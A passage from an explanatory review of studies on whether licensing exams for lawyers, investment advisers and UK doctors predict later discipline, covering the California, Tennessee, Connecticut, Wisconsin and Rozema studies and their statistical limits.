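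Anderson and Muller also offer a much weaker piece of evidence. California often requires disciplined lawyers to retake the bar exam before they can return to practice, and between 2011 and 2018 only 37 of 360 attempts succeeded. There is no matching figure for lawyers with clean records who retake the exam after years in practice, and they might do badly too. In a 2021 study, Foster gave a simulated version of the multiple-choice test to 16 practising lawyers, all of whom had been named "super lawyers". None would have passed, and those with the longest careers got the fewest answers right. They had no incentive to try hard, but the result suggests that lawyers forget much of what the exam tests.

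### What a near-doubling of risk means in practice

Within 35 years, 91 of every 1,000 lawyers in the June group received public discipline, compared with 47 of every 1,000 in the December group. The June group's risk was 1.94 times the December group's, or 4.4 percentage points higher.

If a licensing body could replace 1,000 lawyers from the June group with 1,000 from the December group, it would expect 44 fewer disciplined lawyers over 35 years, but it would also turn away 909 people who would never have received public discipline. Even if it could identify the repeat takers exactly, and their risk really was 12.6 per cent, about 87 in every 100 of them would have had clean public records.

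The exam would also miss many of the lawyers who are later disciplined. If a quarter of the lawyers in a bar of 10,000 joined in June, about 228 of the 2,500 in the June group would eventually face discipline, along with about 353 of the 7,500 in the December group. Around three in five disciplined lawyers would therefore come from the December group, because it is larger, even though its discipline rate is lower.

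The difference still matters, because one lawyer who steals from clients can harm many people and the public record is incomplete. Anderson and Muller take no position on whether California should lower its cut score, since a lower score would also make lawyers easier to find and probably cheaper. They suggest that regulators could instead use exam results to decide which new lawyers to help early in their careers. A weak predictor is easier to justify for this use, because giving someone support they don't need does much less harm than wrongly refusing them a licence.

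### Repeat takers in Tennessee

Kinsler, a law professor and former law school dean, knew how many attempts each of 7,256 practising lawyers in Tennessee had taken to pass the bar exam, so he did not need to estimate their scores. According to Markovic, lawyers who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. In *A literature review of some studies about the bar exam*, on Excess of Democracy, Muller, who co-wrote the California study, reports that Kinsler also found that the risk of discipline rose with the number of attempts, particularly early in a lawyer's career. The same pattern held for discipline for incompetence or lack of diligence, which included failing to communicate with clients.

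The timing differs from that in California, where public discipline in the first ten years was very rare. One possible reason is that the two states' regulators work differently. Discipline rates vary widely by state. In 2019, about 1 in 100 lawyers in Alabama and Iowa received public discipline, ten times the rate in Alaska and Rhode Island. A doubling of risk may therefore involve far more lawyers in one state than in another.

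Above the Law's *Failed The Bar Exam?* (2018) quotes Kinsler's starting assumption that exam failure and professional discipline have similar causes, such as "poor study habits" for exam failure and lack of diligence for discipline. He does not claim that failing the exam leads to misconduct. His assumption is a version of the stand-in explanation. If it is right, the exam predicts discipline partly because passing it takes months of steady work.

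### The dispute over Connecticut

The Connecticut study, by Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, had the most detailed information about each person. States ask would-be lawyers about their past to judge whether they have good moral character, and the researchers wanted to know whether the answers predicted misconduct. They used the admission files of people who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992, which covered criminal, credit and employment history as well as academic records. About 2.5 per cent of the 6,159 lawyers were later disciplined, according to a Law School Admission Council summary, *Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*.

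Both sides of the bar exam debate cite this study. Anderson and Muller say that failing the exam significantly predicted discipline, even after the researchers adjusted for many facts about applicants' character and history. Markovic says that only law school grades and law school rank had independent effects.

The two sides describe different versions of the same analysis and disagree about what the results mean. Anderson and Muller rely on Model 4, which leaves out grades and law school rank, according to Excess of Democracy. In the versions that include grades and rank, exam failure is no longer statistically significant. Anderson and Muller acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the close relationship between grades and bar exam scores.

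A smaller discrepancy concerns law school prestige. LSAC lists both grades and prestige as significant predictors of discipline. According to a passage from the full study, quoted in Excess of Democracy, better grades and a higher school rank were both associated with less discipline, but only the effect of grades was significant. The finding on grades is more secure because both sources report it as significant.

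Exam failure may still matter, even though its effect lost significance. A study of the New York bar exam found a correlation of 0.68 between exam scores and law school grades, after adjusting for how selective each school was. In an ordinary linear regression, including two predictors with that correlation makes the margin of error for each about a third wider than if they were unrelated. Only about 150 of the Connecticut lawyers faced discipline, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

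The result matters most to a licensing body that already has candidates' transcripts, because the bar exam may add little to its ability to predict discipline. It matters less to the question of whether legal knowledge predicts lawful conduct, because law school grades also measure legal knowledge, along with diligence and skill at taking exams. Connecticut lawyers with better grades were less likely to face discipline, so the study does link discipline to a measure of legal knowledge other than the bar exam.

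That link is still of little use for predicting which individuals will be disciplined. LSAC reports that even the significant variables were very poor predictors, because discipline was so rare. An applicant whose risk was doubled would still have only a 5 per cent chance of facing discipline. LSAC doubts that this would justify even preventive action, whereas Anderson and Muller suggest early support.

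The variables that predicted serious discipline also differed from those that predicted less serious discipline, which suggests that disciplined lawyers are not all the same kind of person. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015), a journal article by Levin and colleagues on the same project, examined what 1,343 applicants had disclosed. It argues that some of the links to discipline may reflect the course of a lawyer's career more than any underlying propensity for misconduct.

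### Where lawyers work

The most important confounder in these studies is practice setting, meaning the kind of firm a lawyer works in and the clients they serve. Graduates with good grades from prestigious schools tend to join large firms, while graduates of lower-ranked schools more often work alone or in small firms, where discipline is more common. The Connecticut researchers, quoted by Markovic, note that lawyers in these settings are often disciplined for fairly minor omissions, such as failing to return phone calls, which may be due to a lack of office support.

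A new lawyer at a large firm may have a secretary and an accounts department, and may never handle a client's money. A lawyer working alone has to do the administrative work, keep the accounts and handle clients' money personally, on an income that may vary from month to month. The same person would know just as much law in either job, but their chance of facing discipline would be quite different.

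Anderson and Muller cite a 2001 report by the California state bar, in which lawyers working alone accounted for about two-thirds of complaints in one year and 78 per cent of the cases the bar prosecuted to completion. Merritt's *Bar Exam Scores and Lawyer Discipline* (2017), an early response to the California study, notes that lawyers in solo and small-firm practice receive over 90 per cent of discipline, according to Markovic. These percentages do not give an individual lawyer's risk, which also depends on how many lawyers work in each setting.

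The area of law also matters. Markovic cites an estimate that lawyers in family law, bankruptcy, criminal law and injury claims have a misconduct rate six times that of other lawyers. In Texas, criminal, family and personal injury cases accounted for half of all disciplinary complaints in 2018–2019. Clients in these areas are usually individuals, often going through a bad time, and they may be more likely to complain than a company with its own legal department.

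Enforcement may be unequal too. Regulators learn about misconduct mainly from complaints, as Levin (2015) points out in *The Folly of Expecting Evil*, and they tend to be suspicious of some complaints, such as those from prisoners. Anderson and Muller suggest that graduates of elite schools may be better at hiding misconduct or defending themselves against complaints, which would be a form of exploitation. Enforcement may also be racially biased. In a 2019 study, the State Bar of California reported that it disbarred 1.6 per cent of Black male lawyers and 1.0 per cent of white male lawyers, after adjusting for the number of complaints against them.

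Levin thinks undetected misconduct is unlikely to be very different in kind from the misconduct that regulators punish, since they punish overbilling, conflicts of interest and lying when they discover them. But the chance of detection may still differ between a large firm and a solo practice. Records can also miss a lot of misconduct. In the Connecticut study's application files, no applicant reported academic misconduct, although Levin cites surveys from that period in which 40 to 60 per cent of undergraduates admitted to academic dishonesty.

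Lawyers' workplaces may also affect how they behave, not only whether they get caught. Levin reviews research in which lawyers took their standards from colleagues and other lawyers they dealt with, and in which office size and client demands influenced their conduct. Lawyers encounter almost all of these influences after the bar exam.

Anderson and Muller argue that admitting more people with lower scores will lead to more discipline, whatever the reason for the association. They do not infer that low scores cause discipline. They concede that nobody would limit the number of men in the profession just because men face more discipline than women, but maintain that a licensing body should at least know the likely effect of a lower cut score on discipline.

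This argument is sound as far as prediction goes, but it assumes that lawyers admitted under a lower cut score would have similar careers to existing lawyers with low estimated scores. It also assumes that excluding them would remove the risk. If solo family practice produces complaints whoever does it, other lawyers might take the same work and receive the same complaints. Or the work might not get done, and there would be fewer complaints because fewer people had a lawyer.

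*A Rebuttal to Kinsler's and to Anderson and Muller's Studies* (2019) objects that believing one variable causes another is very different from proving it, and that the data do not support the two studies' "drastic remedies". The first point is correct, but Anderson and Muller had already made it. The second is less fair to them, because they left the choice of passing score to the licensing authorities.

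Comparing high and low scorers who do the same kind of work would show how much of the gap in discipline remains. None of the three studies used actual bar exam scores. Anderson and Muller estimated them, and the Tennessee and Connecticut researchers looked at failed attempts. State bars hold the actual scores, the dates of discipline and records of private sanctions. Anderson and Muller urged them to analyse these records before changing their cut scores, because any effect on discipline might take decades to appear.

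### Actual scores and rated effectiveness in Nevada

Researchers working with the State Bar of Nevada obtained individual exam scores, but used them to study how well lawyers do their jobs, not whether they break the rules. They contacted 1,414 lawyers who had taken the Nevada exam between 2014 and February 2020 and joined the state's bar, and 524 took part. For each participant, they had first-attempt scores on the multiple-choice questions, the practical tasks and the state's own essays, including one on ethics.

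The researchers asked each lawyer to name two supervisors, two peers and a judge who could assess their work. The rating scales came from earlier research by Shultz and Zedeck, who had identified 26 factors in effective lawyering. Each point on a scale had examples of the behaviour that would earn it, so that different raters would apply the scale in the same way.

Scores on the multiple-choice and essay parts had little relationship with the ratings. Some links were positive, but the researchers judged them too small to matter in practice. They expect the same for the new version of the national exam, due in 2026, because it keeps similar multiple-choice and practical parts and candidates will still have to memorise law and work against the clock.

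The true relationship could be stronger. Only 37 per cent of the lawyers took part, and they chose their own assessors, who may have been generous. The lawyers also rated themselves on a subset of the factors, and 99 per cent gave themselves an average of at least 3 out of 5. If the outside ratings were bunched in the same way, they would have left little variation for exam scores to predict. Everyone in the study had eventually passed the exam, so the researchers could not assess people who never did.

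The Nevada study helps show whether the bar exam measures what lawyers need to do their work well. It did not measure misconduct, and a lawyer can impress supervisors and judges while overcharging clients.

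## Lawyers: licensing without a bar exam, and testing conduct rules

A change in licensing rules can provide a natural experiment, which the studies of California, Tennessee and Connecticut lacked. When a state starts requiring the bar exam, whether people from the same law school have to pass it depends on when they graduated. Differences in ability or upbringing are therefore less likely to explain a difference in later discipline.

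Researchers can make this comparison because some states used to offer diploma privilege, which let law graduates practise without taking a bar exam. Virginia introduced it first, in 1842, and 32 states had it at some point, according to Markovic. Most limited it to graduates of law schools within the state. The American Bar Association (ABA) condemned the privilege in 1921, and by 1970 only Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wisconsin still had it. All but Wisconsin abolished it in the 1980s.

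South Carolina's abolition of its diploma privilege makes a poor natural experiment. The state ended the privilege in 1950, immediately before the first class graduated from the separate law school it had set up for Black students. Because the pool of graduates changed at the same time as the rule, comparing lawyers licensed before and after 1950 could not separate the effects of the two changes.

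### Four states that introduced the exam

Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, studied the four states that abolished diploma privilege in the 1980s. In each state, the privilege had covered graduates of one law school. He compared public sanctions against graduates licensed before and after the change, and made the same comparison for lawyers in nearby states whose rules had not changed.

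Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of lawyers with a sanction falls from 5 to 4 per cent at the affected school, and from 5 to 4.5 per cent in the nearby states. Judging by the nearby states, half a percentage point of the school's fall would probably have happened anyway. The other half point is the estimated effect of the new rule.

The results depend on how long the lawyers had been in practice. TaxProf Blog's *Rozema*, which reprints the article's conclusion, gives these figures:

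| Time since gaining a licence | Sanctioned, licensed without the exam | Sanctioned, licensed after passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7% | Between 0.8% and 2.0% |
| 25 years | 5.1% | 3.9% |

The difference at 25 years is 12 lawyers in every 1,000, a fall of about 24 per cent. Rozema expresses this as 0.9 per cent a year and says the effect is unlikely to exceed 1.6 per cent a year. The arithmetic suggests that both figures are proportional reductions. If so, the largest plausible effect over 25 years is about 40 per cent, or two percentage points.

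Keeping risky people out of the profession could explain some of this difference. Markovic cites a study of more than 23,000 graduates of accredited law schools, which estimated that 95 per cent eventually passed a bar exam. If the new requirement excluded 5 per cent of graduates and changed nobody's behaviour, the excluded graduates would have needed a sanction rate of about 28 per cent, had they been admitted, to account for the whole difference. If it excluded 10 per cent, the required rate would be about 16 per cent. Even California's repeat takers had an estimated sanction rate of only 12.6 per cent, over a longer period. Exclusion alone probably does not explain a difference as large as Rozema's main estimate, unless the four states permanently excluded many more people.

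### Other changes at the same time

The study's main weakness is that the states changed more than one rule. All four also adopted the MPRE, the separate test of lawyers' conduct rules, and one tightened its checks on applicants' character, according to Markovic. Rozema acknowledges that he could estimate only the combined effect of the changes. He can't say how much of the fall in sanctions came from testing general legal knowledge, testing conduct rules or checking applicants more strictly.

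He also had no individual records for graduates who were never sanctioned, so he used the number of exam applicants and the pass rate to estimate how many lawyers each school produced after the change. If he overestimated the number of lawyers, he would have underestimated their sanction rate, but his checks suggested that this made little difference. He notes that the comparison group included lawyers in large cities, whose work probably differed from that of graduates in four small states.

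### Why the difference appeared late

Rozema found small differences after the first decade of practice and larger but still modest ones after the second. Markovic says the differences appear later, at 23 years, and argues that any real effect of the exam should appear soon after lawyers take it.

Sanctions early in a career are so rare, however, that researchers could easily miss an early effect. Between 2011 and 2018, lawyers in their first five years made up about 12.5 per cent of the Illinois profession but only 14 of the 943 lawyers the state's supreme court sanctioned, according to JURIST. If the new rules cut sanctions by 24 per cent at every stage of a career, the share of lawyers sanctioned within ten years would fall from 1.7 to 1.3 per cent. Rozema's range of 0.8 to 2.0 per cent includes 1.3, so his results do not rule out an effect from the start of a career.

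The timing is harder to explain if the exam works by preventing mistakes. Lawyers forget much of what they learn for the exam, so if remembering the rules kept them out of trouble, the benefit should shrink over the years. Excluding risky people would have a lasting effect, because they would never enter practice. Markovic thinks the MPRE may matter more than the bar exam, but his objection applies equally to the MPRE, because candidates also take it at the start of their careers.

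### Wisconsin, where most lawyers skip the exam

Wisconsin still admits graduates of its two law schools, Marquette and the University of Wisconsin, without a bar exam if they have taken enough courses in listed legal subjects. Graduates of other law schools must pass the exam. Markovic first compared Wisconsin with other states, using an ABA survey of disciplinary agencies for 2015 to 2017.

Wisconsin's agency received 7.4 complaints a year per 100 lawyers, close to the surveyed states' average of 7.3. It charged 0.16 lawyers per 100 with misconduct, about half the average of 0.31. Wisconsin's lawyers may behave better, or its agency may be less likely to bring charges. Markovic's figures work out to about two charges per 100 complaints in Wisconsin, compared with about four in a typical state.

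He then compared lawyers within Wisconsin, who all answer to the same agency. Of 666 public disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019, 62.0 per cent involved lawyers with diploma privilege, who made up 62.9 per cent of the state's active lawyers. Excluding lawyers who practised elsewhere raised the diploma-privilege group's share of the decisions to 64.0 per cent. Neither figure differed significantly from the group's share of the profession. Wisconsin does not require either group to take the MPRE, so this comparison avoids the main problem with Rozema's study.

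The result does not rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the in-state cases puts the discipline rate of diploma lawyers between 12 per cent lower and 25 per cent higher than that of exam lawyers. Rozema's main estimate implies a rate about 31 per cent higher without the exam, which is just outside that range. But the true range is wider because some lawyers appear in the Wisconsin data more than once, and Rozema's estimate is also uncertain, so the two studies may not conflict.

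The Wisconsin comparison is also weaker than a natural experiment, because the two groups attended different law schools. If the state's own graduates would have had cleaner records anyway, the exam could have a benefit even though the discipline rates were equal. Markovic checked random samples of 50 lawyers from each group and found them broadly similar, although nine of the diploma lawyers (18 per cent) worked for large firms, compared with five of the others (10 per cent).

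Markovic states in his abstract that the exam requirement has no effect on misconduct. He is more careful in the body of the article, where he accepts that Wisconsin might have even fewer complaints if everyone took the exam, and that misconduct might rise if a state with more law schools and a more divided legal market adopted diploma privilege.

### Waiving a second exam

Some states admit experienced lawyers from elsewhere without another bar exam. Chilton, Goldin, Rozema and Sanga studied these waivers in a 2024 working paper, using licensing data up to 2019 and public discipline records from 37 states. According to a review in Jotwell, 2.1 per cent of lawyers who entered states with waivers had a record of discipline, compared with 1.6 per cent of those who entered states without them.

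The reviewer estimates the difference at roughly 30 lawyers nationwide for each year's new entrants. It was also unclear whether the lawyers were disciplined before or after they moved. If before, some may have chosen a waiver state for that reason. Most of them would already have passed a bar exam, so the study mainly concerns the effect of a second exam. The discipline rate was higher still, at 3.0 per cent, among lawyers who never obtained a second licence.

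### Comparing states by cut score

*Examining the California Cut Score* (Winick, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2020) tested whether states with higher bar exam cut scores have less lawyer misconduct, as might be expected if the exam protects the public. It used data from up to 48 jurisdictions for 2013 to 2018. Cut scores in July 2020 ranged from 1290 in Wisconsin to 1450 in Delaware. The study found no significant relationship between a state's cut score and its rate of complaints, charges or disciplinary actions. If anything, states with higher cut scores had slightly higher rates.

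Three members of the team, Frisby, Erman and Quintanilla, also studied cut scores in *Safeguard or Barrier*, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* They set out to test whether lawyers' exam scores predict misconduct, but Markovic describes the analysis as relating the exam's difficulty to complaint rates and other measures of misconduct, a comparison of states rather than individual lawyers. Because the two studies share researchers and a subject, they are not fully independent evidence.

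An invented example shows why the distinction matters. In both states below, lawyers with low scores are twice as likely to be sanctioned as lawyers with high scores, but State B has a stricter regulator:

| | State A: low cut score | State B: high cut score |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers with low scores | 50% | 10% |
| Sanction rate, low scorers | 2% | 4% |
| Sanction rate, high scorers | 1% | 2% |
| Sanction rate, all lawyers | 1.5% | 2.2% |

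Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that high scores lead to more misconduct. The same problem could hide a real link or create a false one. Winick and colleagues say they did not intend to measure whether an individual's score predicts later misconduct. They had exam scores for 85,727 California candidates but used them to study pass rates by race and ethnicity. Their analysis of discipline used only each state's cut score.

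The researchers argue that complaints are a fairer measure than sanctions because the number of complaints does not depend on a regulator's budget. Markovic reports that complaint rates still vary widely, from 4.2 per 100 lawyers in Delaware to 17.8 in Arizona. Delaware and Louisiana both require even experienced lawyers to pass their exams, yet Louisiana's complaint rate is three times Delaware's. With differences this large and fewer than 50 states to compare, a modest effect of the cut score would be hard to detect.

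A state's current cut score is also a poor measure of the standard that most of its lawyers had to meet. Many passed the exam decades ago, when the cut score may have been different, and some joined from other states. The newest lawyers, who faced the current score, are the least likely to have been disciplined yet.

These comparisons are more useful to a licensing body choosing a cut score, since it needs to know the rule's overall effect. The lack of any visible benefit matters because a higher cut score has drawbacks. Winick and colleagues found that at California's former score of 1440, 805 of every 1,000 white candidates eventually passed, compared with 531 of every 1,000 Black candidates. But the data are too noisy to support their claim that a high cut score brings no extra protection.

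### Testing the conduct rules themselves

Someone can know a great deal about contracts and property without knowing the rules for handling a client's money. The MPRE tests more directly whether lawyers know the rules that regulators enforce. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as confidentiality, conflicts of interest and safekeeping clients' funds, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination (MPRE)*.

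One sample question describes a lawyer acting for a wife in a divorce. The husband makes a generous offer, on condition that the lawyer never represents her again in disputes over the settlement. The lawyer recommends it because it is better than anything the wife could win in court. This breaches the conduct rules, which forbid settlements that restrict a lawyer's right to practise. A conscientious lawyer could easily get this wrong, so knowing this sort of rule might prevent a mistake.

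MPRE scores correlate at 0.58 with scores on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, as Markovic notes, so both probably reflect general ability and diligence as well as knowledge of the rules. The MPRE is also not a demanding test. Yoon (2023), in *Student Learning and Incentives*, reports that law students tell many stories of passing with minimal preparation, although roughly a fifth of candidates fail on the first attempt.

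According to Markovic, Rozema estimated in an unpublished manuscript from January 2020, *Lawyer Misconduct in America*, that adopting the MPRE reduced misconduct by 20 per cent. If public sanctions fell by the same proportion in the four states that abolished diploma privilege, the 25-year rate would drop from 5.1 to about 4.1 per cent. That would account for most of the observed fall to 3.9 per cent, so the bar exam could account for very little of it.

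Wisconsin does not fit this account well, because it does not require the MPRE yet has an average complaint rate and a low charge rate. Some of its lawyers probably take the MPRE to qualify in other states, which may blur the comparison. JURIST also found no pattern between states' MPRE cut scores and their rates of complaints or sanctions, but that analysis has the same weaknesses as other comparisons between states. It is also about how hard the test is to pass, while Rozema's estimate is about whether a state uses it at all.

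### Ethics training during practice

Most states require lawyers to take courses throughout their careers, often including some hours on ethics. According to *Mandatory Continuing Legal Education* (Schein, 2020), states justified these requirements as a way to make lawyers more competent and more likely to follow ethical rules. Regular training would also keep lawyers from forgetting the rules, since they would hear them again every year or two.

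Markovic cites a 2019 study by Frank Fagan, *Reducing Ethical Misconduct of Attorneys with Mandatory Ethics Training*, which estimated that an extra hour of ethics training a year reduced misconduct charges by about 10.5 per cent. Fagan used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 2007 to 2014, and compared each jurisdiction with itself as its requirements changed. He found no significant effect of changes in the MPRE cut score, but there were only six such changes, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

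The training estimate seems large. If each extra hour had the same proportional effect, three hours a year would reduce charges by about 28 per cent, more than Rozema's estimate for a package of licensing changes.

It also depends on only 25 changes in 14 jurisdictions, and the raw figures are mixed. After Delaware added two-thirds of an hour, average charges fell from 32 to 26 a year. But charges also fell by half after Montana dropped its requirement, and they rose from about 213 to 249 after New Jersey introduced one. Fagan adjusts for other influences, such as the number of lawyers, but acknowledges that his regressions require several strong assumptions.

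Ethics training could also look more effective than it is if a state adds it after an unusually bad year, because charges might then fall back to normal anyway. The same could happen if the state expands other programmes at the same time, such as treatment for lawyers with addictions, which can replace formal charges.

### What would make the estimates convincing

To study the MPRE, researchers would need to follow individual lawyers in states that adopted it at different times. They could then compare lawyers licensed shortly before adoption with those licensed shortly after. Older lawyers in the same state, to whom the new test did not apply, would help show whether the regulator had become stricter or more lenient. Researchers would have to leave out or separately analyse states that changed other licensing rules at the same time.

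The type of violation would help identify the cause. If the test works by teaching conduct rules, violations of technical rules, such as those on client accounts and conflicts of interest, should fall more than failures to return phone calls. If all violations fell equally, the test might instead be keeping out people who don't prepare. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because better-informed lawyers may also be better at hiding technical violations.

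Yoon has already obtained individual results for everyone who took the MPRE from 2014 to 2021, a period in which Kentucky and Tennessee raised their passing scores. Linking these results to complaints and sanctions would show whether people who barely passed have worse records than those who passed easily. But most of these lawyers are still in their first decade of practice, so researchers may have to wait years for enough sanctions to compare.

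Ethics training would be easier to test. A state could randomly assign some lawyers an extra hour of training each year, then audit a random sample of client accounts in both groups. The audits would find violations that clients never noticed, and random assignment would keep the results from being skewed by states adding training when charges are already high. For licensing exams, regulators could instead vary how much of the test covers conduct rules, then follow the people who took each version. A 2010 change to a US securities exam made this kind of comparison possible.

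## Investment advisers and doctors: exams in other professions

In 2010 the designers of a US qualification exam for investment advisers shifted some of its weight from rules and ethics to technical material. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared the later conduct of people who had passed each version. Those who passed the version with more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. This is better evidence that an exam matters than any study of lawyers offers, because the states that introduced a bar exam changed other licensing rules at the same time.

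### The change to the advisers' exam

The rules and ethics section covers advisers' duty to put the investor's interests before their own, how they may charge, what they must disclose and which business practices are unethical. The technical section covers subjects such as market theory, types of investment and financial reporting. Rules and ethics counted for 80 per cent of the exam before the change and 50 per cent after it, according to MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a summary from one of the researchers' universities.

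The researchers studied nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives who worked for US brokerage firms between 2007 and 2017. They examined each adviser's "record of misbehavior", a phrase from Kowaleski, quoted in the trade magazine Wealth Professional. They looked separately at egregious misconduct, meaning incidents involving fraud, theft or deception. Like a lawyer's disciplinary record, an adviser's record omits misconduct that nobody noticed or reported.

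Misconduct varies between firms, places and years, so simply comparing earlier and later candidates could mislead. Kowaleski and colleagues therefore compared advisers who had the same employer, location and year, and similar qualifications and experience. For example, two advisers might work at the same Chicago branch in 2014, one having passed the exam just before it changed and the other just after. They would have the same managers and regulators, so differences in management or regulation could not explain a difference between their records.

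The two groups could still differ in other ways. Everyone who passed the older version did so before anyone passed the newer one, and people who chose a career in finance before 2010 may have been somewhat different from those who chose it later.

The one-fourth figure is relative, so its practical importance depends on how common misconduct is. If 20 in every 1,000 advisers who passed the newer version committed misconduct, 15 in every 1,000 who passed the older version would have done so. If the rate for the newer version were 4 in 1,000, the rate for the older one would be 3 in 1,000. Either way, the great majority of advisers who took each version would have no record of misconduct.

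### Awareness, attitudes and selection

MIT Sloan reports a similar pattern for egregious misconduct. If the older exam had only prevented mistakes, it should have reduced technical violations, such as charging a forbidden fee by accident, but made little difference to theft. Advisers already know that stealing from clients is wrong, so the researchers concluded that the exam affected what advisers saw as acceptable conduct as well as their awareness of specific rules.

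They inferred this change in attitude from the pattern of misconduct, but that evidence is not conclusive. Some deception is less obvious than theft, and a beginner may not realise that an incomplete disclosure misleads a client. Awareness of the rules could therefore explain part of the difference even here.

The change might also have affected who became an adviser, since someone good with figures but impatient with rules would probably have found the newer version easier. Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that this selection does not fully explain the result either. If the exam worked by keeping out bad candidates, the version should matter most among people with a history of misconduct, but they found that it made little or no difference to how those people behaved.

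Sutherland suggests that ethics training works by making advisers value their reputation more and by making misconduct more distressing to them. An adviser who fears for their reputation is still weighing what they could lose and gain, much like Holmes's "bad man", while one who would feel ashamed has accepted the rule. Researchers cannot tell from misconduct records which change occurred.

### Who responded to the ethics material

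The least experienced advisers responded most to the amount of rules and ethics material on their exam, as did those with no earlier misconduct. Advisers who had already spent several years in the industry responded least or not at all. The researchers suggest that early exposure to the material prepares people to behave well later, an effect they call "priming". Priming may also help explain how an exam can have a lasting effect even though professionals forget much of what they learned for it.

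The exam had less effect on advisers at firms where misconduct was common. The researchers attribute this to misconduct spreading between colleagues. Lawyers also seem to take their standards partly from the people they work with, so an exam that improves conduct in one firm may do little in another.

Advisers who had passed the older version were also more likely to leave an employer during a firm-wide spike in misconduct and financial sanctions, and their departures predicted future scandals at the firm. This suggests the older exam did more than teach people to hide violations, since knowing how to hide them would not give advisers a reason to leave. But they may have recognised the trouble sooner and left to protect their careers rather than out of disapproval.

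The study compared groups of candidates who had to learn different material, and everyone in both groups had passed. It therefore does not show that an adviser who scored 95 per cent would behave better than one who scored 75. The result gives regulators a good reason to test beginners on conduct rules, but it does not justify trusting the highest scorers most.

### UK doctors' exam marks and sanctions

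Researchers have linked doctors' actual exam marks to later discipline, which nobody has yet done for lawyers. The exams test medicine, not law, so this research cannot show directly whether knowing the law predicts obeying it. It can show whether marks in a professional exam predict discipline even when the exam doesn't test legal knowledge.

*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed figures. The researchers studied two sets of exams that UK doctors take a few years after qualifying, one for general practitioners and one for hospital physicians. Both include multiple-choice papers and a clinical exam in which examiners watch candidates deal with patients or actors. The number of doctors ranged from 17,365 for the general practitioners' clinical exam to 37,358 for the physicians' first written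 paper. They used only first attempts, so their data include people who failed.

They then searched the public medical register from September 2008 to January 2017 for sanctions by the General Medical Council, the UK regulator. Sanctions range from a warning to removal from the register. Of the 380,583 doctors on the register at the start of 2017, 1.6 per cent had received at least one sanction during the study.

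Sanctioned doctors had done worse on all five exams, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. For the general practitioners' written paper, the researchers' model is:

log-odds of a sanction = −4.364 − 0.611*z*

Here *z* is the doctor's mark in standard deviations above or below the average. The equation gives these probabilities:

| Mark on the written paper | Predicted chance of a sanction during the study |
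|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 4.1% |
| 1 below | 2.3% |
| Average | 1.3% |
| 1 above | 0.7% |
| 2 above | 0.4% |

Wakeford and colleagues' main finding is that, averaged over the five exams, the odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for a doctor near the bottom of this range as for one near the top. But about 96 in every 100 doctors with very low marks received no sanction during the study. Most of the doctors had qualified less than 20 years earlier, so more of them will receive sanctions later.

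Marks on the written exam only moderately distinguished sanctioned doctors from unsanctioned ones. In a random pair of one sanctioned and one unsanctioned doctor, the sanctioned doctor would have the lower mark about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if marks were unrelated to sanctions.

### How much of the UK link survives adjustment

The 12-fold difference is not adjusted for the doctors' backgrounds. Men and doctors who qualified abroad were more likely to be sanctioned, and exam marks also differed by sex, ethnicity and place of training. For the physicians' first written paper, the unadjusted odds of a sanction were about 11 times higher near the bottom of the range of marks than near the top. When the researchers adjusted for sex, ethnicity, place of qualification and time since qualifying, the odds ratio for a one standard deviation increase in marks rose from 0.55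 to 0.69. This reduces the difference between bottom and top to about 4.5 times the odds, which is still substantial.

Sanctioned doctors also had lower average marks than their colleagues in every group the researchers examined, such as white male UK graduates and women who qualified abroad. Some of these differences could be due to chance because the groups contained few sanctioned doctors. The study did not adjust for specialty or workplace, which matter a lot for lawyers.

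Reverse causation was possible, because the stress of an investigation might lower a doctor's exam marks. But of the 424 sanctioned doctors who took the physicians' first paper, 292 took it at least two years before their sanction, and their marks were already 0.63 standard deviations below average. The timing is less clear for the general practitioners' written paper, which only 162 of 423 sanctioned doctors took that early, but those 162 also had low marks. Stress from an investigation therefore cannot explain most of the link between low marks and sanctions.

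The researchers found no mark above which doing better stopped helping. Each additional standard deviation reduced the odds of a sanction by a similar proportion, for strong and weak candidates alike. They take this as evidence against the idea that a few "bad apples" below some threshold cause most of the trouble, and they warn that lowering a pass mark would lead to more sanctions. But a similar proportional reduction prevents fewer sanctions among strong candidates, because their risk is already lower. In the table above, moving from two standard deviations below average to one below cuts the risk by 1.8 percentage points, while moving from one above to two above cuts it by only 0.3 points.

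### Why medical knowledge might predict sanctions

The General Medical Council can sanction doctors for poor performance as well as misconduct, and it can act over ill health, criminal convictions or inadequate English. The register does not give the reason for each sanction, so Wakeford and colleagues could not tell which doctors were sanctioned for poor performance and which for dishonesty. Some of the link between knowledge and sanctions may come from mistake prevention, since doctors who know less medicine may make more of the clinical errors that bring them before the regulator.

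Wakeford and colleagues favour a version of the stand-in explanation, suggesting that the conscientiousness and concern that lead doctors to study hard probably also lead them to behave well. If they are right, an anatomy test could predict honesty without including any questions about honesty. A similar link between bar exam results and lawyers' discipline would be weak evidence that knowing the law prevents misconduct. But the UK study did not measure conscientiousness, so this is still a hypothesis.

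The clinical exams predicted sanctions better than the multiple-choice papers. When the researchers considered both general practice exams together, a mark one standard deviation higher on the clinical exam went with 43 per cent lower odds of a sanction, compared with 26 per cent for the written paper. *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates* (Tiffin, Paton and colleagues, 2017) studied the UK licensing test for doctors trained abroad, and Wakeford and colleagues report that the test's clinical part was also the better predictor. Clinical exams almost always assess how candidates treat the person in front of them, so examiners see a little of the conduct that the marks are used to predict.

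### US licensing scores and board discipline

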